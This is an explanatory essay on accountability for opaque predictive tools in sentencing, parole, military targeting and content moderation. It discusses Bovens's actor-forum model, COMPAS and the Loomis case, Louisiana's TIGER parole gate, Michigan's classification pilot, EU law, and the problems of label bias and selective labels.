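# Accountability for opaque systems that optimise proxy goals in sentencing, targeting and content moderation

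## What it means for a machine-assisted decision to be accountable

Courts, parole boards, armed forces and online platforms use software to help them decide what happens to people. A judge reads a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. An officer works through a list of people or buildings that a program has suggested as military targets. A platform lets a program delete posts before anyone has looked at them. These programs usually measure a proxy, something countable that stands in for what the institution wants, such as less crime, lawful attacks or less harmful speech. Often the people affected, the officials who use the program or even its makers cannot tell how it reaches a given output, which researchers call opacity. Accountability here concerns who has to explain and justify the decision, to whom, and what may happen to them if their explanation is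 poor.

### An actor and a forum

People use the word "accountability" loosely, in many senses. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an agency. The forum can be a person, such as a superior, a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

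Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right.

Many practices that are called accountability fail this test. A company that publishes statistics about its moderation software is being transparent, which helps a forum do its work, but no forum has questioned anyone yet. Consultation before a launch also fails, since Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact. This is a slight problem for software, because engineers make many of the decisive choices long before the system harms anyone. The solution is to treat those early choices as conduct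 that the actor must later explain.

Bovens's definition does not specify who should sit on the forum. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw on moral philosophy to answer this. They argue that people who contributed to a harm through faulty action are candidates for the role of actor, and that people who suffered the harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. Forums also differ in what they look for. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. A parole board could satisfy a court that it had followed the statute, but not an auditor who asked whether its scores were any good.

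### Answering, taking blame and paying

Answerability is the part of accountability in which an actor gives reasons and faces questions. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* places it in the first step, when the actor explains itself, while Bovens connects the word with the questioning that follows. Answerability includes both, since a reason that nobody can question is little more than a public statement.

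Moral blame requires fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out the philosopher Joel Feinberg's three conditions for fault: the person's act caused the harm, the act made harm inappropriately likely through intent or negligence, and the harm that occurred was of the sort that the act made likely. Legal liability, by contrast, determines who must pay or suffer a penalty. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation without proof of fault.

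People and institutions are often accountable in one sense but not another. An appeals court can review and reverse an American judge's sentence, but the defendant cannot sue the judge for damages. A company may pay a large sum to settle a lawsuit without explaining what it did. An engineer who ignored bad test results may deserve blame even though only the employer is legally liable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum advised keeping accountability distinct from liability to compensate for roughly this reason. An inquiry meant only to find someone to pay can end before it has examined what everyone else did.

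### From past records to a score

Officials were scoring people before they had computers. In 1926 prisoners in Illinois murdered a deputy warden during an escape, and police who searched the office found letters showing that he and other prominent officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission of experts. For its 1928 report, one of them, the sociologist Ernest Burgess, devised a way to rank prisoners by their chance of breaking parole. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces this history.

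Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and compared them on 21 factors such as type of offence, work record and marital status. A man earned one point for each factor on which people in his category had violated parole less often than average. Burgess then sorted the men into bands by total points and recorded the share of each band that had violated. Illinois began using such "experience tables" in 1933. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936), an address to prison officials, described the table at Joliet prison, whose nine groups had violation rates ranging from 1.5 to 76 per cent. Burgess warned that the tables would not serve their purpose if a parole board used them "too mechanically"; its members also had a psychiatrist's report, a criminal history and a hearing with the prisoner.

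Burgess said that outcomes had closely matched the tables, but also that violations at one institution had fallen 24.4 per cent below what its table predicted. The two claims are slightly inconsistent. Burgess credited the fall to the board's care in choosing good risks and to better supervision, but did not compare these parolees with similar prisoners paroled without a table. The officers supervising the parolees had also received each man's predicted risk in advance.

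The factors, which look odd now, included a "social type", with entries such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well. Stevenson and Cox find that Burgess's successors argued at length over how many factors to use and how to weight them, but hardly at all over what the score was supposed to measure. Illinois remained the only state with such a tool until the 1960s. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* dates the wide spread of statistical scoring to the 1970s and 1980s. By the time The Appeal, a criminal-justice news outlet, published its explainer *Risk Assessment*, nearly every American state used statistical scoring in some form.

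Burgess gave every factor the same weight. Modern developers usually have a computer work out the weights from a large table in which each row describes one person from past records. Most columns hold facts known at the time, such as age and number of prior arrests. One column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict, such as whether police arrested the person again within two years. During training, the computer searches for the weights that make the model's estimates fit the labels as closely as possible.

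A toy version with invented weights shows the mechanics. Let

$z = 0.5 - 0.05 \times \text{age} + 0.3 \times \text{prior arrests}$

and turn $z$ into a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A 20-year-old with three prior arrests gets $z = 0.4$, so $p$ is about 60 per cent. A 40-year-old with the same record gets $z = -0.6$ and about 35 per cent. Real tools use many more columns, and some use far more complicated formulas, but the developer still fits them to a label.

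A sentencing judge wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but no dataset records this completely. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have committed no crime. Developers use re-arrest because the data are abundant, and The Appeal argues that the resulting estimate reflects policing at least as much as the defendant's behaviour. Arrests are also both an input and the outcome being predicted, so a person who is often stopped by police tends to be rated as risky for that reason and is then more likely to be re-arrested, which seems to confirm the prediction. Pretrial tools have a similar problem with missed court dates, which developers treat as a sign of flight, though many people forgot or had no childcare. These labels are proxies, and an evaluator has to test separately how good each one is.

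### Three settings

**A risk score before a judge or parole board.** COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), produces a bar chart of scores for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. *Pandora's Algorithmic Black Box* (Wisser, 2019) describes its use in the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three, and the judge cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. The judge formally makes the decision, and the defendant is most directly affected by it, though a future victim also has a stake. The defendant has a forum in which to challenge the sentence, the appeal courts. Loomis took his case to the state's supreme court, which upheld his sentence in 2016. A board decides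 parole, and prisoners often have more limited access to the courts.

Military targeting software combines material such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and phone locations, and proposes people, vehicles or buildings to attack. Developers can train it to look for things that resemble those analysts identified in the past. This resemblance is a proxy for the requirement in the law of armed conflict that the thing attacked be a lawful military target at the time of the attack. A commander or another authorised officer formally decides. The people affected are those in and around the place struck. They seldom learn that software was involved, and they usually live under a different government from the one that attacked. The forums for accountability include superior officers, military investigators, courts martial, parliamentary committees and, at some distance, international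 courts. Most of them belong to the state that carried out the attack, and a bereaved family may have no standing before any of them.

In content moderation, a classifier is a model that sorts posts into those that break a platform's rules and those that do not. It learns from labels, which usually come from human reviewers who marked earlier posts as violations. The labels therefore record how those reviewers applied the rules rather than whether the posts did harm. The model gives each new post a probability of being a violation, and the platform removes posts above a threshold. Staff choose the rules and the threshold, but no person makes the decision on most individual posts. People who post can lose a post or an account, readers lose the chance to see removed posts, and other people suffer when the classifier misses abuse. The first forum for a challenge is normally the platform's own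 appeals process, so the company judges its own conduct. Some users can then turn to Meta's Oversight Board or, in the European Union, to outside dispute bodies and regulators.

### Why the workings stay hidden

People commonly complain of "black boxes" in sentencing, targeting and content moderation, but the term covers largely unrelated kinds of opacity. *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, a 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three. Some opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. Some comes from a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. And some comes from the models themselves, because a large one may combine so many inputs in so many ways that even an expert with full access cannot explain a single output in terms a person would recognise as reasons.

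The Loomis case had at least two of these. The weights in COMPAS were a trade secret, so Loomis could dispute the facts that went into the score but not how the software combined them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson also wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Wisser notes that judges get no special access to the code.

The remedy depends on why the system is opaque. If it is secret, a forum needs the legal power to order disclosure or to have an auditor inspect the system in confidence. If the forum lacks the skill to understand the system, it needs training or its own expert. If the model is too complex to follow, these remedies help little, and the options are to use a simpler model, test the complex one from outside by varying its inputs, or not use it for that decision. Choosing the wrong remedy wastes effort. For example, publishing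 the millions of weights in a neural network would not explain a ban to the banned user, and teaching a judge statistics would not overcome a trade-secret claim.

### How the answer goes missing

A forum that can see everything it needs may still find nobody to question. Nissenbaum's 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* attributes this to four barriers, which Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later updated for systems trained on data.

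The most familiar obstacle to accountability is the problem of many hands. Large groups build software, and the person at fault is typically not the person who caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarising Nissenbaum, notes that a programmer may have made the careless choice but a user's action triggered the harm. Training on data involves more people, because one team frames the problem, another assembles the records, a third selects the model, and any of them may build on a component that another company trained for general use. Cooper and colleagues think tracing a harm through these contributions is technically hard but not impossible. Bovens studied the same problem in government and listed ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a body, start with the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for the whole,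 or judge each person on what he or she did. Bovens thinks the last is morally the most adequate, though a forum that holds the organisation to account doesn't have to work out what each person did.

Nissenbaum's second barrier to accountability is the bug. Programmers have long described errors as a natural hazard of software, as if no one were to blame for them. This excuse is more plausible for trained models, because some error is unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that its developers expect to be right 94 per cent of the time. If it performs as promised, they can call each wrong diagnosis expected. If it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug, even when the cause was negligence or a population unlike the one in the training data. An expected error rate does not excuse anyone from explaining why that rate was acceptable.

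Nissenbaum likened blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the death but intends nothing. People are more tempted to blame computers because computers take over tasks that people used to answer for, and because the inquiry tends to end once "the system" is blamed. Cooper and colleagues object even to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because they think it moves responsibility from developers, owners and operators to the technology.

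The last barrier, ownership without liability, is legal and commercial. Software companies keep the rights of owners while disclaiming responsibility in terms of service that users click through. The makers of risk scores are in a similar position. Equivant owns COMPAS and keeps its workings secret, and Wisser found no effective legal route for holding the makers of such tools to account for their flaws. Unlike the other three barriers, this one does not make it hard to tell who did what, and a legislature could lower it by statute.

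### The questions for an evaluator

Anyone judging whether a system is accountable can work through these questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. What does the institution hand over to the software, and what does a person still decide?
2. Which label did the developers train on, and how closely does it follow the goal?
3. What changes once officials, police or users start acting on the proxy, or trying to beat it?
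4. How often does the system wrongly flag people and wrongly miss them, which groups bear those errors, and who chose the balance?
5. Can a court or an auditor get at the workings, or does a trade secret or a security classification stop them?
6. Can anyone explain a single output to the person it concerns, in terms that person could dispute?
7. When a human reviewer checks the output, how often does the result change?
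8. Does the affected person learn of the decision, and is there somewhere to take a complaint?
9. After a harm, do enough records survive for an investigator to establish what the software put forward and what people then did?
10. Who answers for it, and what if the case falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame?

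## Deciding how much of the decision to hand over

An institution that buys a risk score still has to decide how far the score should determine the outcome. A parole board can read it along with the rest of a prisoner's file, or the law can forbid the release of anyone who scores above a set threshold. The formula makes the same mistakes either way, but only with the board does the prisoner meet an official who could be persuaded that the score is wrong.

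### Four degrees of delegation

At the lowest degree of delegation, the score is one input among many. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis weighed the COMPAS scores alongside other evidence and had to justify the sentence. A higher court can ask for the reasons behind the whole decision, including how much weight the judge gave the score.

The next step up is a recommendation that an official must give reasons to override. Under New Jersey's bail reform, in force since 2017, a judge who departs from the recommendation in a defendant's risk assessment must explain why in the release order. The judge remains answerable, but following the recommendation takes less writing, so a reviewing court may get the fullest reasons in the cases where the software had the least influence. Asking judges for a short explanation in either case would fix this, though it would take more time.

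A gate hands over more of the decision, because the score determines who is eligible and the official sees only those who pass. If a rejected person asks for reasons, the official can truthfully say there was no choice. The legislators who set up the gate, the agency that picked the tool and the threshold, and the developers did have choices. They can explain the rule, but none of them looked at this person's case.

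In a fully automatic decision, such as a platform's classifier deleting a post, nobody reviews the individual case. Staff can give reasons for the rule and the threshold, but nobody can give reasons for a particular removal unless a person reviews it on appeal.

These degrees describe the formal rules, and an official who is allowed to disagree with the score but never does has handed over more of the decision than the rules require.

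### Louisiana's parole gate

In 2024, Louisiana made an advisory risk score a binding requirement without replacing the tool that produces it. Researchers at Louisiana State University built the tool, Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry (TIGER), with the state corrections department about a decade ago, using a $1.75 million federal grant. The Bureau of Justice Assistance described the project as a test of a risk-and-needs tool within a re-entry process. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica, which reported on the system with Verite News in 2025, that prisons were supposed to give the highest-risk people the most counselling, therapy and job training.

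At least some people meant TIGER for parole decisions. *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), a promotional article from LSU, presented the score as a guide to who should get parole, and officials had used it that way since 2018. TIGER's developers expected it to get more people released. The previous tool rated most prisoners as medium risk, and Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who created TIGER with Nordyke, complained that as a result almost nobody was released.

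The article put TIGER's accuracy at 80 per cent or more, against 62 per cent for the old tool, and cited 15 years of records on more than 100,000 released prisoners. It did not define accuracy. If it meant the share of correct predictions, both figures should be compared with the 58 per cent achieved by predicting that nobody would return to prison, since about 42 per cent of people returned within five years. An overall figure also does not show how many people rated moderate would have stayed out of prison, which matters once that rating bars release.

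Prisoners cannot change most of the factors ProPublica listed: the crimes committed, age at first arrest, work history, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Nothing on the list reflects what a prisoner has done in prison to reform. The American Civil Liberties Union's *TIGER Algorithmic Audit*, which uses public records, lists several TIGER models, including one called "dynamic", so the details may vary.

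Before 2024 a low-risk rating made parole easier but was not essential. The wording that the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) replaced let two members of a three-member panel release a prisoner who met a list of conditions, one of which was a low-risk rating. Other prisoners needed all three votes. The new law took effect on 1 August 2024 and, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), demands a unanimous vote and all of these conditions together:

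- no major disciplinary offence in the previous 36 months
- 100 hours of pre-release programming, where the prison offers it
- drug or alcohol treatment, where applicable
- a literacy, basic education or job skills course, or a high school equivalency certificate
- a low-risk rating from a validated instrument

A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed their crime after that date. The score is one of five conditions for parole eligibility, so ProPublica slightly overstated its role by calling it the sole measure. But prisoners can work towards other conditions by taking a course or staying out of trouble, while they cannot change their age at first arrest, which affects the score.

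Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history when he went before the parole board in 2021. The warden vouched for him, a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to parole him. Nearly four years later he was sober and driving a truck. His success doesn't prove that the score was wrong, since many people rated moderate risk will stay out of trouble. But the new law prevents the board from considering whether the score is wrong about Alexander, as it did for Allen.

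About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the board had freed 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. The score explains only part of this drop. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, but at the old grant rate 714 hearings would still have produced about 340 releases. The rest of the drop came from a lower grant rate. Landry had appointed five of the board's seven members, and a single vote could now block release. Hearings also fell for reasons other than the score. The law lengthened the clean-record requirement from one year to three, and the board's director, Francis Abbott, pointed out that a 2017 reform had already released many of the easier cases. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because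 of the score between August and mid-December 2024, which is the clearest figure for the score's own effect.

Alexander has nobody obvious to ask for reasons. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the parole statute, lets the corrections secretary choose the instrument and does not define "low-risk". The department therefore seems to set the line between low and moderate risk, but it declined ProPublica's interview requests and did not respond to questions about the tool. The legislature could summon the department to explain, but the legislature itself created the low-risk requirement. Keith Jones, a former board member, questioned the need for a parole board.

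The legislature has also made an exception to the low-risk requirement. In 2025 it created a special panel to parole immigrants without legal status so that federal agents could deport them, and ProPublica found that this panel did not have to apply the requirement. In August the panel released nine men after considering each for a few minutes, though only one was eligible for ordinary parole. Abbott said that parole for deportation is fundamentally different from release into the community, which is a fair distinction, although a prosecutor's office worried that some of the men might come back. The exception still means that the bar on moderate-risk prisoners is a policy that legislators chose and can change, and that TIGER's predictions did not make it necessary.

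Louisiana's lawmakers have mostly left the low-risk condition for parole alone. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) describes a tidying of the parole rules for juvenile offenders that keeps the condition. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the 2024 law appears to increase punishment retroactively, which the US Constitution forbids, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Thomas v. Montgomery* describes a different argument from Tennessee, where prisoners sued parole board members over a score called Strong-R, claiming that reliance on a flawed tool denied them a fair hearing. That argument seems to apply better to a board that relies on a score than to a statute that makes prisoners ineligible for release before any hearing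 takes place.

Money may eventually matter more than lawsuits. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. The forecast covers the abolition of parole as well as the gate. It also assumes much faster growth than Louisiana has seen so far. In Landry's first two years, the prison population rose by only about 1,700, from roughly 28,000.

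### An advisory score with fixed factors

The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use to decide on release before trial, is a useful comparison. Its nine factors cover age, the current charge, criminal history and missed court dates, and its designers published the weights. It gives one score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for possible violence. A judge then hears from the prosecution and the defence, and decides.

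The defendant can't change these factors either, but a judge at a bail hearing wants to know about the next few months. A parole board is supposed to judge what years in prison have done to someone. The problem with TIGER is that it leaves out those years, and with them most of what the board is there to assess, not simply that it uses fixed factors.

Whether a tool is advisory depends on how courts use it, not on the software. Many courts add a table that converts the Public Safety Assessment's scores into recommended conditions of release. New Jersey also uses the assessment, and its rule about written explanations hands more of the decision to the tool without changing its weights.

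### Michigan's prison classification pilot

It can be hard to tell how much of a decision an agency has handed over, as a case in Michigan shows. The state's corrections department and Recidiviz, a technology non-profit, developed a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels. The department scheduled a pilot at selected men's prisons, starting on 1 December 2026. Prisoners at higher levels have closer supervision, less freedom of movement and less access to opportunities such as vocational training. The new system analyses data continuously, whereas the old one relies on information that staff collect at set intervals.

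The department expects predictions of future violence to become about 30 per cent more accurate. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, noted that the department's announcement did not explain how it had calculated this figure. The announcement also did not specify what information the assessments use or whether staff can override them. Without knowing whether staff can override the system, we cannot tell if it makes recommendations or something close to automatic decisions.

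The 30 per cent improvement could mean several things. Suppose the old system puts 1,000 men in its highest-risk group and 100 of them later assault someone. The new system's top 1,000 might include 130 such men, in which case 870 would face restrictions without going on to assault anyone. Or the department may have measured the chance that the tool ranks a man who later turns violent above one who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 on this common measure, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.63 increases the margin over chance by 30 per cent, but few people in a prison would notice the difference.

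To support the claim, the department would need to publish the outcome it predicted (such as a recorded assault within a year), the measure it used, and results for both systems on the same prisoners. Those prisoners should come from a later period than the ones whose records trained the model, because a model nearly always does better on its training data. The department should also break the results down by race and age.

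Even that would show only that the tool predicts well, not that it makes prisons safer, and the pilot could easily confuse the two. If the system flags a man, staff move him to a stricter level and he assaults nobody, the prediction may have been wrong or the move may have worked. One solution is to record the tool's predictions for some months without showing them to staff, who would keep classifying people the old way. The department could then introduce the tool at randomly chosen prisons first and compare assaults there with assaults at the others. The state cited a national rise of 77 per cent in assaults on staff between 2019 and 2024, which explains why it wants a better system but is not evidence that this one would work.

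A task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, published a decision framework for such purchases in March 2026. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, introduces three worked examples of its use, including one on classification tools in state prisons. The cases are hypothetical and do not rate any product. They are based on the idea that the questions a technology raises depend on the user, the purpose, the people affected, the data, the legal obligations and the agency's capacity for oversight.

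Michigan's pilot shows how these headings apply in practice. The users are classification staff, so the department first needs to settle whether they may disagree with the tool and whether anyone records their disagreements. The purpose is safety inside prisons. TIGER was first used to allocate services and later to block release, so the department would be wise to write down now which later uses it rules out, especially parole. The people affected are men at a few prisons, and the results may not apply to women or other sites. If the live data include misconduct reports, an officer who writes up more incidents will raise prisoners' scores, however the prisoners behave.

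The legal question is what notice and chance to object a prisoner should get before he loses a place on a course because of a score. Departments can easily neglect their capacity for oversight. A department that relies on its supplier to say whether the supplier's model works has nobody who can answer for the model independently.

### European limits on automatic decisions

European Union law directly regulates how much of a decision can be delegated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, express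 their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" seemed to leave a large loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay. When a woman whose loan application had failed asked how it had calculated her score, it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023 (case C-634/21), holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank would not know how the score worked.

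By that reasoning, the decision in Alexander's case was the TIGER rating, since nobody could depart from it. Louisiana is outside EU law, and even in the EU, policing and the carrying out of sentences fall under Directive 2016/680 rather than the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. A binding rating like Louisiana's would be authorised by law but would lack that safeguard. The SCHUFA judgment interpreted the GDPR, but courts would probably read the directive the same way because its wording is similar.

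The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems according to their use. It bans some uses, imposes heavy duties on a list of "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure for others such as chatbots, and adds no duties for most software. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the high-risk list does not include content moderation.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already relies on objective facts linked to the crime. The Act's high-risk list includes law enforcement tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling, and tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. A parole score that a board weighs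 with other evidence would probably be high-risk, while one that settled the matter alone would be much closer to the ban.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Public bodies that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, these duties applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay them until no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Parliament and the Council had to agree to the proposal, so an agency should take its deadline from the consolidated Act.

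### Whether to delegate a prediction at all

The usual argument for handing over more of the decision is that people are inconsistent. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.21*, which set up an earlier pilot of parole scoring, gave its aims as "objectivity and consistency". Members of the state's parole board are assigned to cases at random, yet two of Landry's appointees voted for parole in about 21 per cent of cases and the chair at nearly twice that rate. Because the vote must be unanimous, a prisoner's freedom may depend on which members hear his case.

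There is also evidence that software can predict better than judges. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on bail cases from New York City. In their simulation, releasing defendants according to the model's predictions could have cut jailing by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it, partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who had similar cases. The simulation also assumes that the model's recommendations take effect, but real judges may override them.

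In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue against using machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about them based on the prediction. They examined eight prominent examples, including COMPAS, and found that the same objections applied to all of them. The recorded outcome differs from what the institution cares about, and the people in the training data differ from those the tool will judge. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and even a good prediction may not identify the best action, since a defendant likely to miss court may need a reminder more than detention. Wang and colleagues also object that people often cannot contest these decisions and that redesigning the software does not easily fix the problems. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a tool is not harmful before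 it is deployed.

Parole boards make predictions too, with the same poor records and less consistency. That is a good reason to show a board the score, but a much weaker reason to let the score block a hearing, because a consistent tool can still repeat one mistake for everybody in the same position. An institution that wants some of the efficiency of automation could let a score decide only in a person's favour, so that a good score speeds up release and a bad one leads to a hearing. Releasing someone because of a wrongly good score can still hurt future victims, so the agency would need to check how people with good scores behave after release. Louisiana's old law was a mild version of this. A low-risk rating could cut the votes a prisoner needed from three to two, and someone with a higher rating could still try to persuade all three.

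## Checking whether the system predicts what the institution cares about

Developers usually test a risk score by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes for people left out of the training data. A score can do very well on this test and still mislead a judge, because the records may not match what people did. If police arrest some people more readily than others for the same behaviour, the training data and the test data will both be biased in the same way.

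### The goal and the label

Write $Y^*$ for what the institution wants to know, such as whether a person commits another crime within two years. Write $Y$ for the recorded label, such as whether police arrest the person again in that time. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In a group $g$, the re-arrest rate is

$$P(Y=1 \mid g) = s_g\,P(Y^*=1 \mid g) + f_g\,P(Y^*=0 \mid g)$$

where $s_g$ is the share of reoffenders whom police arrest and $f_g$ is the share of everyone else whom police arrest anyway. With a perfect label, $s_g$ would be 1 and $f_g$ would be 0. No real label is perfect, but the errors do particular damage when $s_g$ or $f_g$ differs between groups. Researchers call this label bias.

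Suppose that 30 per cent of people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest 60 per cent of the reoffenders in the first group but only 40 per cent in the second. If there are no false arrests, the re-arrest rates are $0.30 \times 0.60 = 18$ per cent and $0.30 \times 0.40 = 12$ per cent. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly will rate the first group 1.5 times as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. If police also arrest 5 per cent of the people in the first group who do not reoffend, and none in the second, the first group's re-arrest rate rises to 21.5 per cent and the ratio to nearly 1.8.

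More arrest data would not expose the mistake, because the same rates of 18 and 12 per cent would appear if police caught 60 per cent of reoffenders in both groups and the second group actually reoffended less, at 20 per cent. To tell these situations apart, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the arrest records, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed.

Removing race from the inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because other inputs carry the same information. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses the example of a heavily policed neighbourhood. Living there makes a person more likely to be arrested again, so the address improves predictions of $Y$, but it wrongly suggests that the person is more likely to commit a crime. An extra input can therefore improve a tool's test results while making it worse at predicting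 reoffending. The article also found that a standard model amplified the racial bias already in its training data by 10.66 percentage points, or about a fifth, and attributes this to the human decision to use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending.

Some tests for bias are circular. Courts and prisons in the UK use re-arrest predictions that leave race out. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), evaluators declare many such tools objective because two people of the same age and sex with the same arrest record get the same score. But if police arrested one of them more readily, their matching records don't show that they behaved alike. The paper adds that the best model gets just under 70 per cent of its predictions right over one to two years, which it considers weak given how common re-arrest is.

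### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court can find out whether a defendant will come back for a hearing only by releasing that defendant, so $Y$ is missing for people the judge jails. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

The lack of outcomes for jailed defendants would do little harm if judges jailed people at random, but judges respond to things the dataset leaves out. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age and record, and a judge releases the 60 whose relatives have come to court and jails the other 40. Six of the 60 miss a hearing, so the recorded rate is 10 per cent. The dataset doesn't record whether relatives came, so a model gives all 100 defendants a 10 per cent risk. If 16 of the jailed defendants would have missed a hearing, the true rate is 22 per cent. A court that trusted the score and released everyone would see more than twice as many missed hearings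 as it expected.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes estimates something narrower than what its users want to know. In bail, it estimates the risk of people whom a judge has already decided to release. The usual statistical corrections give extra weight to the released people who most resemble the jailed ones. These corrections fail if judges consistently jail almost all defendants of some kind, because the data then include almost no released defendants of that kind to weight.

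Money also affects which outcomes are missing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge may set bail, which the defendant then either pays or doesn't. Some defendants therefore stay in jail because they can't afford bail, and their missing outcomes are weak evidence of how dangerous the judge thought they were.

Platforms and armed forces have a similar problem. If reviewers mostly label posts that a user or a classifier has flagged, the company learns little about unflagged abuse. An army may investigate some of the places it strikes, but it seldom learns whether the people its software passed over were fighters.

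### The New York bail study

In their bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that New York City assigns bail cases to judges more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. This meant they did not have to guess all the missing outcomes.

Say the lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and the strict judge releases 80. The researchers know how all of the lenient judge's 90 turned out. They can have the model pick the ten riskiest of those 90 to jail, then compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. Both methods jail 20 people in 100, and every outcome in the comparison really happened. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court, the model chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

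This comparison tests the model only on people whom lenient judges released, so it leaves out defendants whom every judge would jail. To simulate a complete release policy, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, and then check how much the results depended on that assumption. The earlier figure of up to 42 per cent fewer people in jail with no increase in crime comes from this simulation. Alternatively, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail. The researchers also reported that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

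The model's main outcome was failure to appear in court, although "no increase in crime" sounds like a claim about public safety. That outcome suits New York's legal question fairly well, because judges there were supposed to base release on the chance that a defendant would fail to appear (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). The study did find reductions in other categories, including violent crime, but it had to measure those through arrests. Random assignment helps with missing labels but can't correct biased ones, because strict and lenient judges' defendants deal with the same police.

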